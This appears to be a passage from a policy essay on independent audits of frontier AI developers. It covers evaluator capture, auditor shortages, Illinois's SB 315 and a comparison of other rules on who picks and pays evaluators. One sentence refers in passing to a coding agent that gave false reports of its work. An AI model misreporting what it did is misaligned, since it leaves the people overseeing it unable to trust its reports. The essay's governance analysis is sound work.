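A regulator or evaluator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees. A central fund removes one cause of capture, the need to please a paying client, but leaves others. Evaluators and developers' staff often know each other, have worked together and think alike about AI, so an evaluator may judge a company leniently without expecting anything in return. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or have close relatives who do, but they admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect.

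Letting a government choose the evaluator is also risky, as the White House's treatment of the American testing centre suggests, because an administration could use the choice to help or punish a particular company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body might be independent of government, like the American accreditor of engineering degrees. Fixed terms and published rules for assigning work would also help, whether or not the body is part of government.

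There may also be too few people to do all this. If an annual audit took about 500 working days, roughly as long as Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, six developers would need 3,000 days a year, or about 14 full-time auditors. Two audits a year would need about 27, which is most of METR's staff. Rules against conflicts of interest would also exclude some of the most experienced people in the field. Compulsory audits could therefore take evaluators away from the research that finds new dangers.

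An annual audit is also slow for this industry. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company might release six models between audits. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the system changes significantly, and they want reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Both measures would keep the findings current but require even more staff. Until there are enough auditors, it would make sense to inspect a few important claims thoroughly and leave routine checks to software.

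### Illinois and the danger of auditing paperwork

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no such requirement.

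In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules forbid the most obvious kind of bribe, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same auditor.

The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties under one section of the act. The main duty is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the developer writes much of the standard the auditor applies. If the developer promises one weak test before each release in its framework, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer ran it. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits in general could become such a "checkbox exercise".

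Checking paperwork can still be useful. An auditor with access to company records could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got its promised computing power, as long as the promise was in the framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that the people responsible for safety have no power to stop a release.

The audit would probably not cover the false reports by our researcher's coding agent. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

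Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and explain its redactions as far as it safely can. The state also gets a redacted copy, so officials may be unable to tell whether the redactions hide a failure. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to see some of them. Lawmakers should probably have given officials a clear right to see the unredacted reports.

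A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and it is trivial for the largest developers. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

It also protects safety employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report one to outside auditors. This looks like a significant omission after the dismissals at OpenAI.

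Illinois could fix the payment problem without creating a new tax. From 2027, large developers must share the state's costs of administering the act. Lawmakers could add the cost of the audits to that fee and let an independent body assign the auditors.

### What other rules require

No rule in force in December 2026 takes the routine choice of evaluator away from the developer.

| Rule | Status | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
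|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The developer | Normally the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, but no duty to have an evaluation | The client; the state designates IVOs | Normally the client |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 2029 | The client | Normally the client |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
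| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company | Normally the company |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Not settled; the Commerce Department would license IVOs | Not settled |

Developers that sign the European Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards a developer for a half-hearted search. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts of its own choosing to evaluate a model, but this power is for investigations, not routine checks before release.

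California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the law, organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods can ask a state agency to designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The two laws should make it easier to recognise a competent evaluator, but developers don't have to hire one.

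The designation may also cover different kinds of work. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 distinguishes audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Only the second would necessarily reveal much about how safe a system is, so buyers should ask which kind they are getting.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation. Still, if a company publicly promises an audit, journalists and investors can ask about it.

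The FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to be assessed every six months. The bill has supporters in both parties but had not become law by December. Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the qualified ones. Congress could prevent that by having someone other than the developer assign evaluators. Illinois allows developers to meet its requirements by following an approved federal law with equivalent or stricter audits, so a federal system of assigned evaluators could replace the Illinois system without a new vote in the state.
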